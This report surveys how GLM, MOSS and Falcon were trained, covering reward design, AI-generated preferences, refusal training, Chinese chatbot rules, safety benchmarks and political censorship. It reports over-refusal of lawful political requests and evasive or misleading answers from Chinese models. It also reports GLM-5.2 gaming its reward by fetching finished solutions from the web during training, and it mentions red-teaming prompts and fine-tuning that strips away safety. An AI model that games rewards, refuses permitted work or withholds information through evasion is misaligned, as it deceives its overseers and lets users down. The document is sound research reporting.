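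Broken JSON also has a more direct solution now. When GLM-4.5 is trained to call a tool, such as a weather service, it receives a reward of 1 if the format is correct and the tool name and every parameter match the expected call. Otherwise it receives 0. In 2023, the developers could only train the model on more examples of correct output.

*GLM-5* describes training in stages, first on reasoning, then on long tasks with tools, and finally on general conversation. For reasoning, the team chose problems that the previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models from OpenAI or Google could. For the long tasks, the team built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects. The team dropped the KL penalty from reasoning training in both GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, and *GLM-5* states that this was done to speed up improvement. The penalty protects against errors in a learned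 reward model, so it is less necessary when a program can check the result.

As with ChatGLM, training GLM-5 for one goal after another made it forget earlier skills, so in a last stage it learns from saved versions of itself. GLM-5 writes an answer, and the saved version that was best at that kind of task scores each token by whether it was more or less likely than GLM-5 to write it. This replaces the separate set of human-written answers that kept ChatGLM from forgetting its name and how to write JSON.

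The team began using a critic again with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to the DeepLearning.AI article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, it went back to PPO because the model's tasks ran so long that the team had to divide attempts into pieces that were hard to average. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the version used. When attempts are grouped, training has to wait for the slowest one, and by then the model has changed. This version instead uses one attempt per prompt, trains on it as soon as it is finished, and updates the critic twice for every update of the model. In a trial on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of real software problems solved rose from 23.0% to 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for an improved version of GRPO.

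Models can exploit checkable rewards too. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 learned to fetch finished solutions from the web during training, until the developers added a filter and a model judge to catch it.

According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and its developers attribute every improvement to post-training. Its score on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, rose from 46.2 to 66.9. Its ability to exploit security flaws grew faster than the developers had expected, and its ExploitBench score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. SiliconANGLE reports that AI agents built the practice environments and wrote the exercises, some of which took days to complete, while another agent checked that they were solvable. GLM-5.4 followed in November 2026, and its developers plan to release the weights once they have finished work on its safety (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

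### What remains of human preference

Human comparisons are still useful where no program can decide which answer is better. For GLM-4.5, annotators compared answers for instruction following, safety and factual correctness, among other things, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. The team combined the reward model's scores with grades from a language model on about 5,000 prompts in 139 narrow categories. For instructions with precise conditions, such as a required format, it combined fixed rules with the reward model and a model critic. It saw no clear sign that GLM-4.5 was exploiting this combination in about 1,000 training steps.

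In GLM-5's last reinforcement learning stage, the rewards come from rules, reward models that return a single score, and language models that write an assessment first. The developers found the reward models more consistent than the language models but easier to exploit through superficial patterns. They don't say how much either still depends on human comparisons.

The team also had experts write answers for GLM-5 to use as examples of good style, because models that learn only from model-written answers tend to become wordy and formulaic.

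## AI-generated preferences in MOSS

For the final version of MOSS, Sun and colleagues at Fudan University had GPT-4 choose the better answers and used a kind of supervised fine-tuning called preference-aware training (PAT) instead of reinforcement learning. ChatGLM's developers had people compare answers and then ran PPO for days on several servers.

The MOSS team avoided human annotation because of the cost. Their preference data contains about 1.7 million comparisons, which would have taken people about 56,000 hours to label at two minutes each. Using GPT-4 would have cost about $50,000 at OpenAI's 2023 price of 3 cents per 1,000 input tokens, assuming 1,000 tokens per comparison.

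They objected to PPO because it is hard to tune and needs four models at once: the chatbot, the critic, the reward model and a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. If all four are the same size, memory use approaches four times that of the chatbot alone, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). Training usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 16-billion-parameter chatbot and an equally large critic need about 512 GB. The reward model and the frozen copy add 64 GB at 16 bits. The server on which the team fine-tuned MOSS has 640 GB, so PPO would leave little room for anything else, whereas PAT trains only one model.

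The team also rejected the simpler option of having MOSS write several answers to each message and showing the user the highest-scoring one, because this multiplies the computation needed for every reply.

### Six answers to each conversation

The team generated 113,000 new conversations with the same mix of topics as its fine-tuning data. It replaced the last reply in each with answers from six models. Four were older OpenAI models, listed here from weakest to strongest: text-ada-001, text-babbage-001, text-curie-001 and text-davinci-001. The other two were gpt-3.5-turbo and the fine-tuned MOSS. For each conversation, GPT-4 compared all 15 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair.

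In this invented example, a user who has been asking about growing tomatoes on a balcony asks why the leaves are turning yellow. The last column shows scores a trained preference model might give.

| Model | Answer | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | Repeats the question | 0 | −6.0 |
| text-babbage-001 | Says that tomatoes are red | 1 | −4.5 |
| text-curie-001 | Says that plants need water | 2 | −2.0 |
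| text-davinci-001 | Names one likely cause | 3 | 0.5 |
| MOSS | Lists five causes, one of them wrong | 4 | 3.5 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Lists five causes and how to tell them apart | 5 | 4.5 |

The preference model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned MOSS, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. The team trained it for one pass over the data with the same pairwise loss as InstructGPT's reward model. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for the pair of gpt-3.5-turbo and MOSS, but only about 0.00003 for gpt-3.5-turbo and text-ada-001. Once the model has learned the obvious differences, it learns almost nothing more from such easy pairs.

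GPT-4 judged each pair separately, so it could prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. ChatGLM's developers removed such circular choices from their data, but Sun and colleagues don't mention doing so.

OpenMOSS's download page for MOSS describes the preference data differently, as about 180,000 conversations with answers from the fine-tuned MOSS alone. In the paper, the team explains that it decided against using several answers from the same model because, in early tests, gpt-3.5-turbo and similar models had trouble telling which answer was better. The download page may therefore describe an earlier dataset. If so, the final model it mentions may differ from the one in the paper.

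### Why 96.6% accuracy was easy to reach

The best preference model matched GPT-4's preferences on 96.6% of the pairs kept out of training. ChatGLM's larger reward model matched human choices only 65% of the time, but this doesn't mean it is worse. Sun and colleagues attribute the 96.6% to the large differences in quality between the six models. GPT-4 is also probably more consistent than a group of annotators, who often disagree with one another.

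Only one of the 15 pairs compares gpt-3.5-turbo with MOSS, the two models most likely to give good answers. A preference model that ranked the other 14 pairs correctly and chose at random on this one would be correct 96.7% of the time. The real errors were probably spread more widely, since two bad answers can also be hard to rank. Still, the published accuracy doesn't show that the preference model can rank two good answers. It could even have done well by recognising which model wrote an answer.

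Later work at Fudan gives further reasons for doubt. For *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), including several of MOSS's developers, trained one reward model on Chinese answer pairs judged by hired annotators and another on English pairs from Anthropic. The Chinese reward model was more accurate, which the researchers attribute to larger differences in quality within the Chinese pairs. Where it disagreed most strongly with the annotators, it scored the much longer answer higher, often one with invented facts. On a question about who the gymnast Zou Kai is, for example, it scored a long answer with the wrong birthplace and year of birth far higher than a short, correct one.

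Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model was about as accurate after 200 training steps as after a full pass through the data, but PPO gave unsatisfactory results when it started from the 200-step version. They concluded that accuracy alone is not enough to judge a reward model.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, examined how clear and close comparisons affect training. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's human comparisons and measured the strength of each preference by the average difference between the two answers' scores. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, but on only 54.4% of pairs with a difference near zero, which is barely above chance. AI feedback therefore seems a good substitute for human feedback on easy comparisons. On close ones, human labels are unreliable too, so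 the low agreement doesn't show that GPT-4's choices were the wrong ones.

*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that reward models learn faster and generalise better from clear preferences than from ambiguous ones. But Wang and colleagues found that the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences was not the best training set on its own. The training loss quickly fell to zero and the model picked up surface patterns. Soft labels, which set the target probability for the better answer slightly below 100%, improved the result considerably, but the MOSS team used ordinary labels.

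### From scores to quality labels

For PAT, the team took 100,000 conversations from its fine-tuning data and used the preference model to score the last reply in each. It sorted the conversations into six groups by score and labelled the groups 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100.

Suppose the tomato conversation is also in the fine-tuning data, with a reply that scores 2.1 and falls into the fourth group. The training text consists of the statement about MOSS's identity, the earlier messages, the question about yellow leaves, a marker that opens MOSS's turn, the label "quality: 60" and the reply. The team trained the fine-tuned MOSS on such texts for two passes. When someone asks MOSS about yellow leaves, the program always inserts "quality: 100" before MOSS writes, so MOSS continues with the kind of answer that followed this label in training.

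The rule for conditional probabilities shows what an ideally trained model would do:

$$p(y \mid x, 100) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\; p(100 \mid x, y)}{p(100 \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is an answer, and $p(100 \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the answer gets the top label. If a fifth of the answers to some kind of question get the top label, asking for 100 makes the model imitate that fifth. The model still learns general knowledge and language from the other answers. PPO isn't limited to the answers in the data, because the reward model scores whatever the chatbot writes during training. This also lets the chatbot learn to exploit the reward model's errors. That is less of a danger with PAT because its training answers are fixed in advance.

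The choice of conversations is a problem, however, because gpt-3.5-turbo had written all the replies in the fine-tuning data, so the preference model had to rank answers from a single model. The team had found such comparisons too hard for gpt-3.5-turbo and left them out of the preference data.

Sorting by score also compares answers to different questions, but the pairwise loss only teaches the preference model to compare answers to the same question. ChatGLM's developers corrected for score differences between tasks, whereas Sun and colleagues describe no such correction. If poems usually score high and equations low, the label mostly reflects the type of task, and MOSS will rarely have seen an equation with the label 100.

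The size of the score differences is also uncertain. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that ordinary comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much, so a reward model has to infer the size of the difference from how it generalises across comparisons. GPT-4's choice counts the same whether gpt-3.5-turbo narrowly beats MOSS or easily beats text-ada-001. PAT still relies on these differences when it divides answers into six levels.

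### Comparison with SFT and PPO

The team also trained the fine-tuned MOSS with PPO, using the same preference model and prompts. It then compared the SFT, PPO and PAT versions on the 1,200 real user prompts it had used to test SFT. According to the paper's text, PPO and PAT both beat SFT, and PAT performed comparably to PPO. The shares of wins, ties and losses appear only in a chart. The last column of the table gives the range of leads that fit both the shares and the text, whichever share represents ties.

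| Comparison | Shares of the three outcomes | Lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| PPO against SFT | 41.5%, 31.5%, 27.0% | PPO by 4.5 to 14.5 |
| PAT against SFT | 40.1%, 32.6%, 27.3% | PAT by 5.3 to 12.8 |
| PAT against PPO | 35.8%, 33.1%, 31.1% | At most 4.7 either way |

With 1,200 prompts, chance can produce a lead of four to five points. Both methods therefore probably improved on SFT, but the test can't show whether PAT or PPO is slightly better. The gains are also small compared with those from better fine-tuning data, since the second SFT version of MOSS led the first by almost 55 points.

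It is hard to know how good the PPO version was. Sun and colleagues report only one set of settings, with a single pass over the prompts in batches of 32 and a KL coefficient of 0.02, as in InstructGPT. They left out the pre-training text that OpenAI had mixed in. Zheng and colleagues found that a standard version of PPO could collapse. The reward kept rising, but the answers became longer and more uniform, and neither people nor GPT-4 found them better. To prevent this, they developed PPO-max, which combines several measures to stabilize training. The MOSS paper doesn't mention PPO-max, so a better-tuned PPO might have beaten PAT. But the team wanted an alternative partly because it had found PPO hard to tune, and PAT did as well with a simpler procedure.

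The gain over SFT may not come from the labels, either. PAT gave the model two more passes over 100,000 conversations, and the paper reports no version trained on the same conversations without labels or with random ones. It also doesn't test whether asking for 20 instead of 100 produces worse answers, which would be the most direct check that MOSS learned what the labels mean. Sun and colleagues don't name the judge. If it was GPT-4, the same model supplied the preferences and graded the result.

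### Which versions the public received

Outside researchers can't run these checks on the original models. OpenMOSS released the base model and the SFT versions with and without tools. In 2026, its download page still listed the preference model, the final MOSS trained with it and the preference data as due for release "in the near future". In autumn 2025, OpenMOSS's 18 datasets on Hugging Face included the fine-tuning conversations for both SFT versions but not the preference data.

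The SFT version of MOSS that people could download had not gone through preference-aware training. Users could easily assume it had, because the model card *moss moon 003 base* lists that training as the last step in making MOSS. Fudan released the PPO-max code and the reward models from the later project under the name MOSS-RLHF, but these are based on Meta's LLaMA rather than on MOSS.

### Earlier methods and AI feedback today

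Sun and colleagues call PAT a variant of Hindsight Experience Replay, which OpenAI researchers introduced for robots in 2017. If a robot arm misses its target, that method records the attempt as a success at reaching wherever the arm ended up. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling applies the idea to language models by rewriting an instruction to match the answer the model gave. In both methods the new label is usually correct because it is made to match the outcome, while in PAT an imperfect preference model estimates the label.

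MOSS's procedure is more similar to Quark, a 2022 method that sorts a model's own texts by reward, puts a label for its reward level before each text, and gives the model the best label when generating text. Quark repeats this with new texts as the model improves, while MOSS went through the procedure once, with another model's answers.

AI feedback also predated MOSS. In December 2022, Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to written principles. Anthropic used AI feedback only to judge harmlessness and relied on people to judge helpfulness, whereas the MOSS team left all the comparisons to GPT-4.

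By 2025 and 2026, large developers were routinely using AI feedback, usually alongside other signals. The ChatGLM developers combined AI feedback with fixed rules and reward models for GLM-4.5 and GLM-5. OpenAI had other models help supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra.

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI improved an 8-billion-parameter model by training it to prefer a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of an even smaller model, without a judge. This supports the MOSS team's use of models of unequal strength, but the Allen Institute researchers trained the chatbot directly on the pairs, so no preference model had to rank two good answers.

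## Training the models to refuse, and tests of their safety

Developers have two main ways to keep a chatbot from giving harmful answers. They can train the model to refuse, so that it writes a refusal as it would any other answer. They can also run a filter, a separate program that checks users' messages and the model's replies and blocks some of them. People who download a model's weights get the refusals it learned in training, but not the filter on the developer's website.

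According to OpenAI's November 2022 announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT*, OpenAI tried to make the model refuse inappropriate requests, but it would still sometimes follow harmful instructions. OpenAI also used its Moderation API to warn about or block some types of unsafe content, and expected it to miss some harmful text and flag some harmless text. OpenAI's *New and improved content moderation tooling* describes the API as a set of GPT-based classifiers that assess whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm.

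Three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI published guidelines on what it should decline, such as content that promotes hatred of a protected group. OpenAI admitted that fine-tuning sometimes fell short of its intent (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI can also stop users of its service from sharing a problematic chat or ban their accounts, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. A developer has no such control over a model that runs on someone else's computer.

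### What the developers of the open models did

To teach MOSS to refuse, Sun and colleagues at Fudan used 38,873 red-teaming prompts, which try to draw harmful answers out of a chatbot, from Anthropic. Text-davinci-003 was not much help in writing such prompts, because OpenAI had trained it to be harmless. Text-davinci-003 wrote the conversations, as it did for the rest of the first version's data, so MOSS learned to refuse mainly what OpenAI's model would have refused.

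All of these prompts were in English and made up only about 3% of the first version's data, so refusals in Chinese depended on transfer from English. The second version's data had 74,575 harmlessness conversations, 7% of the total, but Sun and colleagues don't break these down by language. They describe the later preference-aware training as a way to improve helpfulness, but it used the same mix of topics, so about 7% of its conversations were probably about harmlessness too.

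ChatGLM's annotators considered safety and helpfulness together when they chose the better of two answers, whereas OpenAI's labellers had put helpfulness first when they produced InstructGPT's training data. Hou and colleagues counted harmful or toxic content as unsafe, along with anything that could provoke controversy, which could include an accurate answer to a political question. If a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, an annotator worried about safety might choose a refusal, while one thinking of the user's needs would choose a list with a warning. The reward model is trained only on the choice and not the reason for it, so the developers can't later give safety more weight without collecting new judgements.

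Zeng and colleagues describe more safety measures for GLM-4 in 2024. They removed blacklisted pages and text containing sensitive keywords, which are not public, from the pre-training data, and dropped any alignment example that seemed risky. A red team keeps asking the model difficult questions, and people correct its harmful answers for use in further training. Falcon's developers, by contrast, had not filtered the text of pages by keyword.

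The Falcon team left safety to those who deploy the models. Almazrouei and colleagues strongly recommend that deployers test for bias and harm in their intended use, and the model card lists production use without a risk assessment as out of scope. They suggest that RLHF could make Falcon more robust against hostile requests, but didn't apply it. The only safety check they report measured the toxicity of the pre-training text with Perspective API, a classifier for rude or disrespectful text. The text was about as toxic as The Pile, though they point out that the classifier misses social bias and other harm. Falcon's chat versions may still have learned to refuse some requests, because most of their fine-tuning conversations came from OpenAI's models.

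### Toxicity and truthfulness tests of MOSS

Sun and colleagues compared MOSS with four other models on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence beginnings from English web text. The others were LLaMA and Alpaca, with 13 billion parameters each, and GPT-3 and InstructGPT, with 175 billion each. Each model completed the sentences once without further instructions and once with a request to be polite, respectful and unbiased. MOSS had the lowest toxicity. The researchers published the scores only as a chart.

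The MOSS paper concludes that its harmlessness conversations were sufficient, though few. But it does not test a version of MOSS trained without them. The roughly one million other conversations also show a polite assistant, which might have had the same effect. The toxicity test also doesn't measure whether MOSS refuses dangerous requests, because a courteous answer to such a request would count as non-toxic.

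The team measured honesty with TruthfulQA, on which the fine-tuned MOSS overtook Alpaca. Only answers that were both true and informative counted, so a model could not do well by refusing everything. LLaMA's score had fallen when Stanford researchers fine-tuned it to make Alpaca, and Sun and colleagues suggest that Alpaca's data lacked examples of honesty. But it is doubtful that such examples explain MOSS's gain, because the second version had only about 5,000 honesty conversations. If these resembled the first version's, they mostly dealt with the chatbot itself rather than common misconceptions.

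### What Chinese law requires of public chatbots

China regulates chatbots mainly through the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. These are the articles that most affect a chatbot's answers:

| Article | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 4 | Uphold "Core Socialist Values". Produce no content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity and social stability, and none that promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity or false and harmful information. Prevent discrimination. |
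| 9 | Accept responsibility as the producer of the content. |
| 14 | On discovering illegal content, stop and remove it, correct the model through further training, and report to the authorities. |
| 17 | Undergo a security assessment and file the algorithm, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. |
| 19 | Explain the training data and labelling rules to inspectors on request. |

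Article 14 calls for both filtering and further training, because a filter can stop an answer at once and training changes what the model writes.

The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, including those offered through a programming interface. Companies, universities and other institutions that develop or use a model without offering it to the public are exempt. The text doesn't mention publishing weights. A company that builds a public chatbot on ChatGLM2-6B is a provider, but a student who runs the model on her own computer is not. The rules can still affect downloadable models indirectly, because a company such as Zhipu AI must follow them in its public service and may release models trained in the same way.

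Article 17 of the Measures covers only certain public services, although *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the Measures as requiring government approval of every Chinese model before release. ChatGLM-6B, MOSS and ChatGLM2-6B all came out before the Measures took effect, but older Chinese rules on online content already applied to public websites.

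In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that set thresholds for the security assessment. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should answer. The second sample has to include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider can't pass by refusing everything that sounds political. The document also requires providers who build on another developer's model to use one already filed with the authorities. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654, took effect in November 2025.

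According to Pan and Xu, providers completed the filing process for 238 services in 2024. From April to July 2025, the internet regulator ran a campaign against the abuse of AI. The regulator reported that the company Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources, and that 360 and another firm had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### Safety benchmarks

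In *SafetyBench*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed safety comparison of ChatGLM2-6B with OpenAI's models. They collected 11,435 multiple-choice questions in seven categories from existing datasets, Chinese school exams and ChatGPT, and translated them so that each is in both Chinese and English. The scores below are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly with no examples in the prompt.

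| Model | All, Chinese | All, English | Physical health, Chinese | Physical health, English | Offensiveness, Chinese | Offensiveness, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 88.9 | 95.5 | 93.2 | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 80.4 | 78.8 | 78.4 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 78.7 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 73.3 | 69.9 | 68.7 | 67.1 | 64.8 | 71.4 |
| Guessing | 36.7 | 36.7 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 |

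ChatGLM2-6B was 7 points behind GPT-3.5-Turbo in Chinese and 9 points behind in English. Part of this gap comes from the questions that ChatGPT wrote, which make up much of three categories. On questions from other sources, ChatGLM2-6B scored higher than GPT-3.5-Turbo on illegal activities (79.5% against 78.5%) and mental health (84.2% against 82.0%), but lower on privacy and property.

The test measures whether a model recognises what is safe, which depends partly on general knowledge, such as how to keep food from drying out in a microwave. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 made some of its mistakes because it didn't know a word or a news event. To find out whether the scores predict behaviour, they turned 70 difficult Chinese questions into ordinary requests and judged six models' answers by hand. The models' scores on the original questions correlated with their shares of safe answers,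 at 0.99 for narrowly worded requests and 0.91 for open ones. ChatGLM was not among the six, and the requests were not designed to trick the models.

The researchers could not test Chinese companies' hosted services on the full set because the services' filters blocked many questions, hiding how the underlying models would have answered. They removed questions with highly sensitive keywords and kept 2,100 in Chinese. With five examples in the prompt, the hosted ChatGLM2 scored 86.8% on this subset and GPT-4 scored 89.7%. The researchers could not score iFlytek's SparkDesk in several categories because its filter still blocked too many answers.

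Zeng and colleagues later tested the May 2024 version of GLM-4 on the same subset. It scored 87.2%, compared with 87.5% for Claude 3 Opus and 87.9% for the latest GPT-4 Turbo at the time. With 2,100 questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The GLM team names physical health as the area where GLM-4 fell furthest behind the GPT-4 models, but its table shows a larger gap to the original GPT-4 on unfairness and bias (66.0% compared with 73.3%). SafetyBench is not fully independent of the ChatGLM project, since three of its authors worked on the paper about ChatGLM's reinforcement learning.

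*CHiSafetyBench* (2024) separately tests whether models can recognise risks and whether they refuse risky requests, using 1,567 multiple-choice questions and 563 requests in Chinese. *SafeDialBench* (2025) uses conversations of several turns in which the user tries to get around the model's safety training. It scores how well the model identifies unsafe content, handles it and stays consistent. In English, ChatGLM3-6B scored between 6.66 and 8.06 across six topics. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a French model of similar size, scored higher on every measure, by at most 0.42. Newer models were not always safer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 6.50 for identifying unsafe content on legal topics, while the older Qwen-7B-Chat scored 8.10.

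### Refusals and errors on political questions

SafetyBench leaves out politics because the expected answers might differ between Chinese and English contexts. Pan and Xu, however, wrote 145 questions about Chinese politics, based on events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They put each question to nine models in 100 separate conversations, in Chinese and, for all but one model, in English. The ChatGLM version they tested dates from before 15 August 2023, so it belongs to the first or second generation.

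When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10% of the questions, compared with 32% for Baidu's Ernie Bot, about 36% for the 2025 DeepSeek model and 60% for Baichuan. GPT-3.5 refused none, and the other models from outside China refused at most 2.8%. About 8% of ChatGLM's answers were completely inaccurate, within the 6% to 10% range of the non-Chinese models, while DeepSeek's rate was about 22%. ChatGLM's refusals are therefore much better evidence of political restriction than its errors.

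Some wrong or incomplete answers kept information from users as effectively as a refusal. One Chinese model's answer identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. Other answers questioned the premise or left out the main point. For example, an answer about internet censorship didn't mention the blocking of foreign websites. Users who don't know the facts may not notice that anything is missing.

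Different training data could explain some of the results, but Chinese text is probably not the main cause. If it were, each model should behave very differently in the two languages, and Pan and Xu found that the language mattered much less than where the developer was based. A general lack of ability is also an unlikely cause, because the gap between Chinese and other models shrank on 30 less sensitive questions.

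ChatGLM's low refusal rate might be due to its release before the Measures took effect, but this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its university origins might also explain the difference. They accessed the models through APIs, so the rates may include the effects of filters as well as refusals learned in training.

Current Chinese models respond very differently depending on whether a request concerns China. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, but no GLM model. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. The table shows the share of English requests that the models refused.

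| Models | Set in China | Set in another country | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to help with the same petition in Chinese cities. Since the activity was the same, general caution can't explain the difference. The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, though this sensitivity was much weaker.

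The Chinese models refused 59.7% of requests to organise people and 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, the refusal rate rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising. The models also refused 41.7% of requests that only criticised a government, which is over-refusal because these requests were lawful and involved no organising. Misunderstanding did not cause these refusals. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead, the three that never declined this task correctly identified 95.2% of those that only criticised a government.

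Refusal rates alone can also make a model look more helpful than it is. In Chinese, the four models often avoided a request without openly refusing it, for instance by referring the user to official channels. Such replies made up 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English.

### What remains in downloaded weights

The wording of a refusal can indicate where it comes from. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) distinguishes error messages and prewritten replies, which suggest a filter, from refusals that the model writes itself. A refusal in the model's own words isn't always censorship, since the model may lack information about the person it was asked about.

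*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) cites earlier research that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to its parameters, so the restrictions are in the model's weights as well as the service. A company abroad that downloads such a model can therefore pass on political restrictions without knowing it, even though the Chinese rules don't apply to its service. No comparable study has established how much of ChatGLM's 10% came from its weights.

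Fine-tuning can break a model's safety alignment. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) describes this as a known problem that leaves anyone who adapts a model needing additional protection. It applies to ChatGLM, MOSS and Falcon, and their developers can't correct a copy that someone else has changed. Whoever runs the model can add a filter, but *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) found that filters often reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text.

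## How the models score against ChatGPT

Whether an open model matches ChatGPT depends on the version of ChatGPT, the language of the test, whether the developers tested a base model or a chat version, how many solved examples the prompt contained, and who graded the answers.

Changing only the version of GPT-4 can change which model scores higher. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues compared GLM-4, the large successor to ChatGLM, with several versions of GPT-4. The scores are percentages.

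| Test | GLM-4, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, knowledge in 57 subjects | 83.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 93.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 61.3 | 52.9 | 73.4 |
| BBH, 23 difficult reasoning tasks | 84.7 | 83.1 | 88.2 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 39.9 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| HumanEval, Python programming | 78.5 | 67.0 | 88.2 |

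GLM-4 scored higher than the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on five of six tests, all but MMLU, and lower than the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo on all six. The paper's abstract says that GLM-4 rivals or outperforms "GPT-4", which is true only of the older version.

### MOSS against GPT-3.5 on users' prompts

In tests from 2023, "ChatGPT" usually means gpt-3.5-turbo, the model OpenAI offered to programmers from March of that year. Sun and colleagues compared the supervised fine-tuned version of MOSS with gpt-3.5-turbo on 1,200 real user prompts. MOSS won 26.86% of the comparisons, tied 31.89% and lost 41.25%.

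MOSS won or tied in 58.75% of cases, but this doesn't put it ahead of ChatGPT, because gpt-3.5-turbo won or tied in 73%. MOSS's share of wins is 43% if each tie counts as half a win, and 39% if ties are excluded. The 14-point lead of gpt-3.5-turbo is too large to be due to chance. The paper reports no such comparison for the later version of MOSS with preference-aware training.

The gap was much wider on MMLU. Sun and colleagues report that the fine-tuned MOSS matched the average human rater. MMLU's raters had no specialist knowledge and got about 35% right, while GPT-3.5 scored 70.0%. The researchers suggest that average human knowledge is enough for helpful answers, and their users' prompts partly support this, since many were requests for writing, chat or ideas. But anyone who judged MOSS's knowledge by the 59% would greatly overestimate it.

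### Falcon-180B on four English tests

Falcon's developers compared Falcon-180B's scores on four English multiple-choice tests with those OpenAI had published for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of the tests, WinoGrande, requires the model to work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. Another, the ARC Challenge, consists of difficult school science questions.

| Test | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Falcon-180B |
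|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10 | 85.5 | 95.3 | 89.0 |
| WinoGrande | 5 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 87.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 25, but 2 for Falcon | 85.2 | 96.3 | 87.8 |
| MMLU | 5 | 70.0 | 86.5 | 70.6 |

Falcon-180B scored higher than GPT-3.5 on all four tests and almost matched GPT-4 on WinoGrande. Its lead on MMLU is small enough to be due to chance, which can produce a difference of about one point even with 14,000 questions. Falcon was probably at a slight disadvantage on ARC, because it had fewer examples in its prompt than OpenAI's models did, and more examples usually help a base model.

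The comparison depends on the choice of tests. On HumanEval, Falcon-180B solved 35.4% of the programming problems, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5 and 67.0% for GPT-4. The Falcon team tested the base model, which few people would use as a chatbot, and published no comparable results for Falcon-180B-Chat.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more than the choice of model. In these tests the model doesn't write an answer. The program computes the probability that the model gives to each option and picks the most probable one. A long option has a lower probability because it contains more tokens, so testers usually adjust for length. Some also divide by the option's probability when it follows only the word "Answer:":

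$$\text{score} = \frac{p(\text{option} \mid \text{question})}{p(\text{option} \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

This removes the advantage of phrases that are common whatever the question. Testers can also list all the options in the prompt before they ask for an answer, as in a school exam. The Falcon team tried both changes on the ARC Challenge, with no solved examples:

| Method | Falcon-7B | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
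|---|---|---|---|
| Options not listed | 44.5 | 56.7 | 63.7 |
| Options not listed, score divided as above | 49.5 | 59.0 | 63.9 |
| Options listed | 27.4 | 62.1 | 83.5 |
| Options listed, score divided as above | 24.8 | 61.3 | 81.6 |

Listing the answer options in the prompt raised Falcon-180B's score by 20 points but lowered Falcon-7B's by 17, to little better than guessing. Small models apparently can't use the list. The Falcon team listed the options when comparing Falcon-180B with GPT-3.5, because OpenAI had done so. If the team had left them out, Falcon-180B would have appeared about 20 points worse than GPT-3.5 instead of slightly better. Most papers don't publish their prompts, so readers often can't check whether two models were tested in the same way.

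### Chinese exam questions

English tests translated into Chinese contain few questions about Chinese law, history or literature. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues) therefore uses 13,948 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects from Chinese school, university and professional exams. *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has more than 11,500 questions in 67 subjects, including everyday topics such as Chinese food and driving rules. Both teams ran their main tests in 2023.

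| Model | C-Eval, no examples | C-Eval, five examples | CMMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 71.0 |
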